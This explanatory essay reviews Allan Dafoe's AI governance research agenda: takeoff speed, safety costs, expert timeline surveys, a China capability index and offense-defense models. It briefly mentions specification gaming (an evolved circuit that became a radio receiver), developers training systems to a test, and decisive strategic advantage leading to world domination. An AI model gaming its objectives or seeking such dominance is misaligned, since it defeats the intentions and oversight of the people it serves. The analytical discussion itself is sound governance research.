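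- AI systems may become good at AI research and speed up the development of their successors.
- Companies or governments may invest far more in research.
- A system may be expensive to develop but cheap to run, so that its owner can deploy it on a huge scale as soon as it works.

One example Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris was AlphaGo. He said it surprised the world because DeepMind had put so much talent and money into a problem without others realizing it, not necessarily because of a technical breakthrough. In another example, he estimated that training a system could take up to 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A developer that had just trained its first general AI could then use the same computers to run perhaps 10 million copies.

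The route through missing inputs is the least obvious, and Dafoe illustrates it with a small formula in footnote 20 of the agenda:

*f*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*)

This means that progress equals the smallest of three inputs. Dafoe doesn't say what the inputs are, but *X* could be algorithms, *Y* data and *Z* computing power. He gives two starting points, and the table follows each until progress reaches 1.

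| Situation | *X* | *Y* | *Z* | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck: only *X* is missing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *X* arrives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overhang: only *Z* is present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *X* arrives, but *Y* is still missing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Y* arrives too | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottleneck case, researchers have enough data and computing power but lack the right algorithm. Once they find it, progress goes from 0 to 1. In the overhang case, they have only the computing power, and a better algorithm achieves nothing until they also have the data. The computing power is an "overhang" because it is available before the other inputs are.

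Bottlenecks and overhangs are two ways of looking at the same thing, as Dafoe says. The data and computing power in the first row of the table also can't be put to full use until another input improves. But identifying the bottleneck helps a forecaster decide which input to watch, while the size of the overhang indicates how far progress could jump. If *Y* and *Z* had both grown to 5 while *X* stayed at 0, raising *X* to 5 would take progress from 0 to 5. Someone who had measured only the performance of AI systems would have had no warning.

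Under the formula, if *X* rises slowly from 0 to 1, so does progress. Progress jumps only if the missing input arrives quickly, which is more plausible for an idea than for a new chip factory.

It also assumes that no input can make up for a shortage of another. If progress were the average of the three inputs, the arrival of *X* in the bottleneck case would raise it only from two-thirds to 1. AI developers can often compensate for a weaker algorithm with more data or computing power, so the real relationship is probably somewhere between these two.

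Dafoe distinguishes overhangs of hardware, data and insight. If the first general AI could run on a laptop, the world might go from having none to having many millions, because the laptops already exist. An aggressive actor could also seize poorly secured computers. The data overhang includes the internet and the digitized textbooks that a machine might one day understand. His example of an insight overhang is a 2017 paper by Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind. Their game-playing program learned the whole range of rewards that might follow an action, instead of only the average, and did much better as a result. Researchers could have had this idea earlier, and Dafoe suspects there are others like it that people or AI systems could still find.

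An AI system that found such ideas could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI accelerates the development of the next. In a footnote, Dafoe says only that the "autoregressive parameter" would have to stay above 1. One way to read this is that each gain in capability leads to another gain *a* times as large, where *a* is the parameter. If *a* is 0.5, a first gain of 10 leads to gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If *a* is 1.5, the gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and so on, and they keep growing for as long as *a* stays at that level. It might not stay there for long, because under the minimum formula, better algorithms would stop helping once computing power became the scarce input.

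Dafoe described the Atari game Frostbite to Wiblin and Harris as evidence that progress can be abrupt. AI systems played it very badly from 2013 to the middle of 2015, and anyone extending that trend might have expected human-level play between 2050 and 2100. By the end of 2015, researchers had published superhuman results. Other games showed steadier improvement, and Frostbite is only one task, so it is evidence that progress can be rapid, but not that it is broad.

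Dafoe doesn't take a side in the agenda on whether AI will make rapid general progress. He cites Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in support of the idea. He cites the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Katja Grace and Ben Goertzel against it, or at least against the idea that it would happen in one place. The skeptics' best evidence is that technology has usually advanced gradually, unevenly and in many places at once.

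The dispute affects how much attention artificial general intelligence (AGI) deserves. Dafoe defines AGI as AI that can reason broadly across domains. He thinks the concept is more useful for strategy if three things are true: general reasoning brings a bundle of capabilities with it, AGI has transformative effects, and it arrives early. He finds the second plausible but can imagine the other two being false. General reasoning might come in several kinds that machines master at different times, and AGI might be much harder to build than a system that is superhuman at surveillance, hacking or even inventing.

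Dafoe argues that sudden progress is worth studying even if it is unlikely. In his 2019 slides, he quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on a 1939 argument with Enrico Fermi. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions.

### What safety costs

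The other important technical unknown for governance is how much effort it takes to make an AI system safe. Dafoe calls the relationship between effort and result the "safety production function". Just as an ordinary production function relates a factory's output to its labor and machinery, Dafoe's relates a system's safety to the money, talent, computing power and evaluation time that developers put into it. Developers can also make a system safer by limiting its speed, its generality or the actions it can take. Dafoe includes norms and institutions that encourage people to report risks, so the function isn't purely technical.

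The limits explain why safety may come at the expense of performance. For example, a company could keep its system off the internet, which would make it safer but less useful. But safety and performance don't always conflict. Dafoe distinguishes accidents that happen because a system is "too dumb" from those that happen because it is "too clever". Better technology tends to reduce the first kind, so a company that wants a good product will do some of the safety work anyway. The second kind can get worse as systems improve. In one experiment, a program meant to evolve a circuit that produces an oscillating signal instead evolved a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

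Dafoe calls the three cost ranges above "easy", "medium" (10 to 100% of the cost of developing the system) and "hard or near impossible". He compares the task at the hard end to a moon landing without a single test launch. A further option is that we don't know which range applies.

Dafoe doesn't present the figures as estimates, and his earlier workshop slides show how loose they are. The slides used +10% for "not too hard", +100% for "hard" and +1000% for "extremely hard". So 100% was a typical hard case in the slides but marks the border between medium and hard in the agenda.

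The slides also list features of the problem that a single percentage leaves out. One is whether developers can do the safety work alongside the rest or only at the end. If safety adds 50% to the cost of a two-year project, a second team working in parallel might cause no delay, but testing the finished system could take another year. Two others are whether anyone can demonstrate that a system is safe and whether the people involved agree on what "safe" means. Dafoe kept these in the agenda as separate questions.

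People who agree that the cost is medium can still disagree about what will happen. Dafoe describes four versions of this view:

- Companies already have good reasons to pay for safety.
- They don't yet, but a few accidents will lead customers, courts or regulators to change that.
- Their incentives will never be quite right, but people will muddle through, as they have with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.
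- Profit, power and overconfidence will keep developers from being patient enough to get it right.

This disagreement is about institutions and human behavior, so better knowledge of AI wouldn't be enough to settle it. Dafoe points out in a footnote that the view that accidents will teach people to be careful can be right only if accidents they can recover from happen before one they can't.

Dafoe argues that governance becomes much harder if the trade-off between safety and performance is steep, or if small differences in performance bring large economic or political rewards. He gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose that making a system safe reduces its performance by either 2% or 20%, and that each 1% of lost performance costs the developer either 0.5% or 5% of its returns.

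| | Rewards depend weakly on performance | Rewards depend strongly on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reduces performance by 2% | 1% of returns lost | 10% lost |
| Safety reduces performance by 20% | 10% lost | 100% lost |

In the top left corner, many companies would accept the loss, perhaps with some pressure from customers or regulators. In the bottom right, a careful company loses everything, so appeals to its conscience are unlikely to work for long. A modest technical disadvantage can also be serious in a market where the best product takes most of the sales.

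An agreement helps most if the rewards depend on outperforming others. If every developer accepts the same 20% reduction, none falls behind. But each could gain a lot by secretly breaking the agreement, so the others would want inspections and penalties. This is why Dafoe says a steep trade-off may require "more extreme solutions", while a gentle one would let the world manage without radical new institutions.

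The kind of safety problem also affects which institutions would help. Dafoe mentions protection for whistleblowers, a role for AI scientists in decisions, technical verification, and negotiations over a system's goals. Whistleblowers are especially valuable if only a company's own engineers can see that a system is dangerous, but inspectors can take on more of the monitoring if outsiders can test it reliably.

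### How to choose a question

Dafoe tells researchers to follow their interests and comparative advantage, and explains how to recognize an important, tractable or neglected question. A question is more likely to be important if it could reveal or address a crucial consideration, or if the answer would directly inform an urgent policy decision. It is tractable if the researcher can describe a promising way to answer it, can work on it in isolation, or can reduce it to a matter of fact. It is likely to be neglected if the answer wouldn't directly add to anyone's profit or power and the question falls outside the established disciplines.

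In his 2017 Boston talk, Dafoe used the study of war to illustrate importance. Most wars kill relatively few people, but the two world wars caused most of the deaths. Someone who wants to reduce deaths from war should therefore give particular attention to rare, very large wars, even if colleagues think such wars will not happen again.

The criteria often conflict. A survey of public opinion is tractable because researchers know how to carry one out and don't need to solve another problem first. The question of what values humanity would want its institutions to pursue is at least as important, and Dafoe says its whole cluster is underdeveloped, but it is hard to see what would count as an answer. He doesn't say how much weight each criterion should have.

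In the Wiblin and Harris interview, he explained why he had not ranked the problems. Some are more important than others, he said, but nobody knew enough to pick out the core ones that were also precise enough to work on separately. He wanted to match people with problems instead of moving everyone to a single one. He suggested self-contained projects, such as case studies of the physics laboratory CERN or the International Space Station as examples of international cooperation.

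He did single out one kind of work as the highest priority. His colleague Carrick Flynn called it "disentangling" research, which means working out what the problems are. But it is hard to get many people to do it at once.

Wiblin pointed out that newcomers to AI safety could read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, to understand what the work looked like, and he asked whether AI policy had an equivalent. Dafoe said there was no single paper, but that he was working on one about the research landscape. The resulting agenda covers far more topics than *Concrete Problems*, so it is less useful to someone who wants a well-defined first project.

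Dafoe's agenda contains a partial ranking, but the ranking depends on what the reader expects from AI, and he never states it in one place.

| If a researcher expects that ... | Dafoe's reasoning implies that ... |
|---|---|
| AI will suddenly improve at most tasks | The order in which capabilities arrive matters less |
| AGI will arrive within ten years | Domestic politics and public opinion matter less |
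| AI will soon give countries a strategic military advantage | Security will dominate, or at least heavily shape, economic questions |
| Other forms of transformative AI are many decades away | Countries may compete to cut taxes and welfare, which deserves study |

Two people who disagree about the technology should often disagree about which political questions to study. That is a good reason to work on the technical landscape early and to avoid putting everyone on the same political question while the technology remains so uncertain.

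A broad list also helps a new field because economists, historians and philosophers can find ways to contribute, and because people probably do better work on questions they care about.

The disadvantage is that researchers may choose questions their own disciplines already reward. In the interview, Dafoe warned against this with the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. He wanted questions to determine methods, not the other way around. But his written advice to favor tractable questions and existing expertise pushes researchers toward what they already know how to study. Without a ranking, they also can't easily notice when nobody is working on an important question.

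Dafoe intended personal advice to make up for some of this. He told Wiblin and Harris that GovAI and 80,000 Hours, the careers organization behind the podcast, would try to help people find a suitable problem. This may have worked well for those who got in touch, but a group of about a dozen people couldn't advise a whole field. Asked how newcomers could get started, Dafoe said it was partly a matter of emailing someone, perhaps Carrick Flynn.

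## Assessing AI progress: the survey of AI researchers and the index of China's capabilities

Much of Dafoe's advice about which questions to study depends on how fast a researcher expects AI to improve. The second chapter of the agenda is about how to estimate that speed. In it, Dafoe asks researchers to measure the inputs to AI development and the performance of the resulting systems, model how the inputs affect performance, and forecast future progress.

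Dafoe's colleagues published two studies that begin to assess AI progress before version 1.0 of the agenda appeared. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which Dafoe co-authored, is a survey of machine learning researchers on when they expected AI to outperform people. It was published before the first draft of the agenda. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) includes an index that compares China's AI capabilities with those of the United States.

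### Measuring inputs and extending trends

Dafoe lists computing power, talent, data, insight and money as the likely main inputs to AI progress. He wants usable measures of each, broken down by company and country, because a global total doesn't show who is ahead. Money and chips are fairly easy to count, but insight is much harder to measure because a count of published papers leaves out whatever companies keep secret.

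The simplest way to model progress is to extend a steady trend in one input. Dafoe says in a footnote that the trend must be likely to continue and the input must have a known relationship to outcomes that matter. The standard example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The computing power a dollar can buy was growing before the chip was invented, and Dafoe cites data on it that go back to 1900. But he also cites an estimate by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, that this growth had slowed, with a recent doubling time of three to five years, compared with 1.2 years over a 25-year period.

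The total computing power used to train leading AI systems had grown far faster. Dafoe takes his figure from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, who found in May 2018 that it had doubled every 3.5 months for about five years. At that rate, it grows elevenfold in a year and about 145,000-fold in five years. If a dollar bought only two or three times as much computing power at the end of the five years, the remaining growth, a factor of at least 45,000, must have come from spending more, training for longer or using hardware better. If it all came from spending, another five years of the same growth would raise the cost of a $1 million training run to at least $45 billion, which was a good reason to doubt that the trend would last.

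Later estimates are lower. In 2024 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. The two estimates aren't perfectly comparable, because they cover different systems and years. Over five years, Epoch AI's rate would multiply computing power by 1,000 to 3,000, about 1 or 2% of the increase that a 3.5-month doubling time would give.

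An accurate trend in computing power meets only Dafoe's first condition. The second requires working out what the extra computing power achieves. Dafoe suggests modeling an "AI production function" that relates progress to computing power, talent, data, investment and time. Such a model might use a system's past performance and the trends in its inputs to predict how long it will take to beat people at a task. He complains that experts usually make occasional predictions, don't measure how accurate they were, and then perhaps change their minds. He would prefer rival schools of thought to make many comparable predictions that others could check. If the predictions failed, researchers would at least have "hard evidence of our ignorance".

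### What makes a good forecasting target

In Appendix A of the agenda, Dafoe gives six criteria for choosing the predictions that are most useful to check.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and compares the results with the time skilled people need for the same work. A system's 80% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that it completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of the longest such horizon any system will reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 3 among the public. Suppose the target is for some system to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year.

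Dafoe's first criterion is relevance. A target should indicate an important economic, security or technical achievement. This target does well, since companies could hand over a lot of work to a system that reliably did half a day's programming.

The second is accuracy. Let *E* be the important event and *Y* the event that a system reaches the target. Dafoe wants two probabilities to be close to 1:

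*P*(*Y* | *E*) ≈ 1 and *P*(not *Y* | not *E*) ≈ 1

The first condition rules out misses, in which the event happens but no system reaches the target. The second rules out false alarms, in which a system reaches the target but the event does not happen. In the METR example, *E* could be that AI systems can take over half-day programming jobs in ordinary companies. Systems that could do this would probably also pass METR's tests, so misses should be rare. False alarms are more likely, because test tasks tend to come with clear instructions and definite scoring, while a real job may involve a vague request and a colleague who changes her mind. Developers can also game a target by training systems for the test.

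False alarms matter most when the event is unlikely. Suppose *E* happens in 100 of 1,000 possible futures and both of Dafoe's probabilities are 0.95. Systems then reach the target in 95 of the futures with *E* and in 45 of the 900 without it, which are the false alarms, so reaching the target makes *E* about 68% likely. If the second probability is only 0.8, there are 180 false alarms, and the likelihood of *E* after systems reach the target falls to about 35%, which is still below even odds.

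Third, the target should be specified well enough that a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking for clarification, a test Dafoe borrows from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. METR's published number mostly meets this test, but the question should also specify how it will be resolved if METR changes its tasks or never tests the best system.

Dafoe's fourth criterion is that forecasters should be unsure whether the target will be met soon, because people learn most from events with a probability near 50%. In information theory, the outcome of such an event provides one bit of information, while the outcome of an event with a 1% chance provides only about 0.08 bits on average. The METR target was a good choice in April, since half of the superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours or less and half predicted 3.5 hours or more. But METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model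 on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so the last people to answer may have had better information than the first.

The fifth criterion, "epistemically temporally fractal", means that success at near-term forecasts should indicate success at long-term ones, which is more likely if the same causes operate over both periods. The experts in the survey expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Whoever is right about 2026 deserves somewhat more trust about these dates, provided that progress continues to depend on the same things.

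Finally, a set of targets should be "jointly maximally informative". Targets of 3.5 hours and eight hours overlap heavily, since any system that reaches the second has also reached the first. Combining one of them with targets for robotics, persuasion or surveillance would be more informative.

### When researchers expected AI to outperform people

By these standards, the main question in the survey by Grace and colleagues was a poor forecasting target. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines being able to do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than people. Most respondents thought this was decades away, so nobody could soon check whose estimate was best. Expert guesses may still help governments, which have to plan for distant events too.

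The survey went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues in machine learning. Of these, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence was more demanding than the one in an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which required a machine to do most human professions only as well as a typical person.

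Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, for example the years by which they thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve showed a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

They also asked some respondents when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than workers. The average chance reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122 years, or in 2138. The 50% date is 77 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, which makes little sense. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level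 machine intelligence.

The surveyed researchers also expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive before their own profession was automated, even though such a machine would have to do AI research better than people. Their median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had gone to college. Perhaps thinking about a particular job reminds people of difficulties that they overlook when they think about tasks in general.

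A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which an AI milestone would have a given chance of being reached, and others for the chance that it would be reached by a given year. The two questions are equivalent, but in a regression, the first led to waiting times about 29% shorter. Since nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, Grace and colleagues averaged the results from both.

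The respondents also disagreed with each other. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, and those who had studied in North America within 74. Neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's dates. These results make it hard to treat the average as the profession's considered opinion.

Respondents had fewer citations on average than a sample of non-respondents (about 2,700 compared with 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 compared with 11.1). Neither characteristic was related to the forecasts, so these differences probably had little effect on the results. A more serious bias would have arisen if people with strong opinions about AI had been more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues left the topic out of the invitation to prevent this, but they couldn't rule it out entirely.

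Respondents' median probabilities for the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity were 20% for an "extremely good" outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an "extremely bad" one such as human extinction. The survey also included an excerpt of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system could be dangerous because it does exactly what people specify. About 70% of respondents thought he had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but only 8% considered it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field, and 63% considered it less valuable.

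Almost half of the researchers surveyed (47%) wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. In a later survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the share was 68%. Support for safety research had probably grown, but the later survey defined it broadly, including work to make systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which few engineers would oppose.

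### How Dafoe used the survey

Dafoe's figures for transformative AI, a chance of about 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty, come from the survey. The first is close to the 10% within nine years that Grace and colleagues report, although they count from 2016 and Dafoe counts from 2018.

The 25% figure isn't in the text of their paper, but Dafoe could have read it off the published curve. It is plausible, since a straight line between 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years gives about 22% after 20 years. But he attributes both figures to the "median respondent", while the published forecast is an average over all respondents.

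A more important problem is that he used only the question about tasks. On the question about occupations, the researchers surveyed gave a 10% chance within 20 years, less than half of his figure. A reader of the agenda would not learn that the same survey included a much later forecast for something that should happen at the same time or earlier.

Dafoe warns in the footnote that the respondents' forecasts "should not be regarded as especially reliable", because nobody had shown that their probabilities were well calibrated, and they weren't experts in forecasting or in the overall development of AI. (Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.) He adds that "more careful approaches" lead to a similar timeline, but doesn't name the approaches.

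Grace and colleagues acknowledge Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted worse than crude extrapolation, but they argue that technical progress is often more regular than politics and that an average of many forecasts usually beats a randomly chosen one. Averaging cancels out individual errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

In his chapter on AI safety, Dafoe writes that a majority of the survey's respondents thought superhuman AI "very likely to be beneficial", but also gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was bad or worse. Neither statement follows from the published medians. The medians for good and extremely good outcomes add up to only 45%. The 15% seems to be the sum of the medians for bad and extremely bad outcomes, but most respondents' totals needn't reach that sum. Suppose three people give a bad outcome chances of 10%, 0% and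 20%, and an extremely bad one chances of 0%, 5% and 30%. The medians are 10% and 5%, but only the third person gives a total of at least 15%. Dafoe had access to the individual answers, so he may have checked, but he doesn't say so.

### Later surveys and overtaken forecasts

Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. She has since led three more rounds of the survey. Almost all the questions in the 2023 round are identical to earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can see how opinions changed. The table gives the year in which the average forecast reached 50%.

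| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, although AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first reported the 2059 forecast for tasks. The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the survey's dates and methods. Grace's team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analyzed 1,580 of them. The team thinks the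 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

The forecast date for all tasks barely moved in the first six years, then moved 18 years closer in little more than two. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably a major cause. Well-calibrated forecasters also revise their forecasts when surprised, so one large revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were unreasonable. But the date moved another five years closer in the next round, which may mean that researchers were slow to recognize how fast AI was improving. The gap between tasks and occupations has shrunk since 2022 but is still more than half a century, and Portfolio reports that the team behind the survey can't fully explain it.

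The median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, although AI Impacts notes that another survey with a similar question had found 2%. In 2024 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, double the 2023 figure. The mean was 18.3%, with about half of the respondents giving at least 10% and a quarter giving at least 25%.

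Critics disagree about which way the surveys are biased. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 round may have leaned toward alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Both could be true, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful has reason to expect large benefits and large dangers. If such people are overrepresented, the forecast dates would be too early and the estimates of extreme outcomes, good or bad, too high.

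It is easier to judge the 32 narrower milestones in the 2016 survey, which are closer to what Dafoe recommends in Appendix A. The respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years, by mid-2026. Events have overtaken several forecasts, mostly in work with words, code and mathematics:

- They expected AI to write a high-school history essay that would receive high grades in about 2026. Chatbots could do this by 2023.
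- They expected AI to write simple algorithms in Python, such as one that sorts a list, in about 2024. OpenAI's Codex could do so in 2021.
- They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

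The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late, even though the task was clear and many respondents were well qualified to assess it. They expected AI to produce theorems good enough for top mathematics journals only in about 2059, which now also looks far too late. But they were too optimistic about laundry. They expected a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a typical shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot could do that then.

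The errors in the forecasts depend on the kind of task, so moving every date forward would not correct them. High-level machine intelligence requires every kind of task, including folding laundry. The forecast of a 10% chance of reaching it by 2025 was not clearly wrong, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

### Ding's index of AI capabilities

The survey covers progress in the field as a whole. Dafoe also wanted to know where AI inputs and capabilities were located, and he singled out China as "relatively poorly understood and potentially pivotal". He referred readers to Ding's report for an overview.

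In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. Ding examined the plan and asked how far China was from that goal. He identified four drivers of AI development (hardware, data, research, and the commercial AI sector) and found one to three measures of each. The table gives each country's share of the world total.

| Driver | Measure | China | United States |
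|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of programmable chip, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commercial sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
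| Commercial sector | Equity funding for AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

The index is the average of four drivers, each of which is the average of its own measures. China scored 5.8, 20, 16.8 and 25.9 on the drivers, for an overall score of 17. The United States scored 46.2, 5.5, 37.3 and 41.1, for an overall score of 33. Ding concluded that China had about half the AI capability of the United States and was behind in every driver except data. This was a useful correction, because many commentators at the time were describing the two countries as nearly level.

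The scores depend heavily on the weights. Data counts for a quarter of the index. If it counted for half, as someone who considers data "the new oil" might argue it should, China would score about 18 and the United States about 23.5, and most of the gap would disappear.

The index also assumes that a country can make up for a shortage of one input with plenty of another. Dafoe's formula for progress, in which the scarcest input sets the limit, assumes the opposite. Applied to Ding's four drivers, it gives China a score of 5.8, set by its hardware, and the United States 5.5, set by its data. It is hard to believe that China was level with the United States, let alone slightly ahead, and the problem is probably the measure of data. Google and Facebook collected data from people all over the world, so the number of mobile phone users in the United States is a poor measure of how much data American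 companies had.

The hardware measures show who makes chips, but in 2018 Chinese developers could buy American ones. Chip production became a much better guide to a country's access to hardware after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The commercial measures are unstable. China received 6.6% of investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016, but 48% of the funding for startups in 2017. A few very large deals that year could have made much of the difference.

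Ding mostly measured inputs, and more recent comparisons show that a large gap in inputs can accompany a small gap in performance. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Yet private investment in AI in 2024 was almost 12 times as high in the United States as in China, at $109.1 billion compared with $9.3 billion.

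Votes on everyday questions may hide differences in harder work, so the 1.7% probably understates the American lead. But the lead is still far smaller than investment alone would have led one to expect. Chinese companies could learn from research published elsewhere, and reproducing a result costs less than achieving it first. In the footnote that cites Ding, Dafoe wonders whether China could take a decisive lead in AI without becoming more scientifically open. Some Chinese companies did become more open in one respect. DeepSeek, for instance, lets anyone download its main models, which also helps foreign competitors catch up if they fall behind.

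## The offense-defense balance: a formal answer to a question about strategic properties

Ding's index compares how much AI capability two countries have, but their security also depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A country can fall behind a rival and still be safe if AI mainly helps defenders, but even a small gap may be dangerous if it mainly helps attackers. In the first chapter of the agenda, Dafoe asks researchers to work out such "strategic properties" of AI.

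### Why strategic properties affect cooperation

Dafoe lists many properties, and at least five of them bear directly on relations between states:

- offense or defense bias: whether, for a given goal, it costs relatively more to defend or to attack;
- destruction bias: whether it is easy to destroy things of value, even if it is hard to capture them;
- first-mover advantage: whether actors gain by developing or using a capability before others do;
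- decisive strategic advantage: whether someone could get far enough ahead to "achieve complete world domination", in Bostrom's words;
- dual use: whether dangerous or military AI systems are hard to tell apart from safe or commercial ones.

These properties matter because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make other countries less safe. Suppose a country builds AI tools for breaking into foreign computers and says it only wants to deter attacks. Its neighbors can risk believing it if networks are easy to defend, but otherwise they have a reason to build similar tools or even to strike first. Dual use makes this worse, because the neighbors can't easily check what the country is building. A first-mover advantage leaves less time to negotiate and encourages developers to hurry, which other researchers have modeled as a race. A decisive strategic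 advantage would make the winner's earlier promises worthless, since nobody could enforce them.

AI could also make cooperation easier. Dafoe asks whether it could mediate disputes, monitor agreements without exposing the participants' secrets, or enforce contracts that commit countries to heavy penalties.

Dafoe writes that defense-biased technology broadly makes a world of several great powers more stable, but he doesn't predict whether AI will favor offense or defense. In a footnote he mentions two people who expected it to favor defense. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, conjectured that it would in cyberspace. The AI researcher Yann LeCun believed that narrow defensive systems would beat general AI because they are specialized. Dafoe points out that by the same logic narrow offensive systems should beat general AI too, so specialization alone doesn't favor defense.

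In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe replaced such conjectures with a model. They had already drafted the paper when the agenda came out.

### A balance that changes with investment

Political scientists usually describe the offense-defense balance as a ratio. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1.

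Garfinkel and Dafoe object that a fixed ratio assumes the total amount spent doesn't matter. Even if $3 million spent on attack is just enough to overcome $1 million spent on defense, $6 million may not be just enough to overcome $2 million. The usual definitions also treat every attack as either a success or a failure, but a cyberattack can partly succeed, for example by shutting down part of a power grid.

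Garfinkel and Dafoe start instead from a function *F*(*A*, *D*), the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. Depending on the conflict, "success" could mean the land an army captures or the number of secrets a hacker steals. They derive two measures of the balance from this function:

Ratio for success = *D* / (the smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *s*)

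Success from a ratio = *F*(*D*/*r*, *D*)

The first measure fixes a level of success, *s*, and compares the defender's investment with the smallest attack that would achieve *s*. The second fixes the ratio of the defender's investment to the attacker's, *r*, and gives the attacker's expected success. A higher value of either measure means that attacking is easier.

Both measures depend on *D*, so the balance can change when both sides spend more, even if their technology stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "scaling". For example, a wall along half a border does little good because attackers can go around it. A defender who spends twice as much and covers the whole border gets far more than twice the protection. The Maginot Line, France's chain of fortifications, didn't extend along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Cost was one reason for the gap, so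 Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides.

### The invasion model

In their first model, an attacker tries to push ground forces through a border with *N* possible points of attack. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its *D* units evenly, with *D*/*N* at each point. The attacker concentrates its forces at as few points as possible, but it can use no more than *M* units effectively at any one point.

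Defenders have a local advantage because they can fight from behind cover. If the attacker sends *a* units to a point, the force that breaks through there is

*a* − *B* × *D*/*N*

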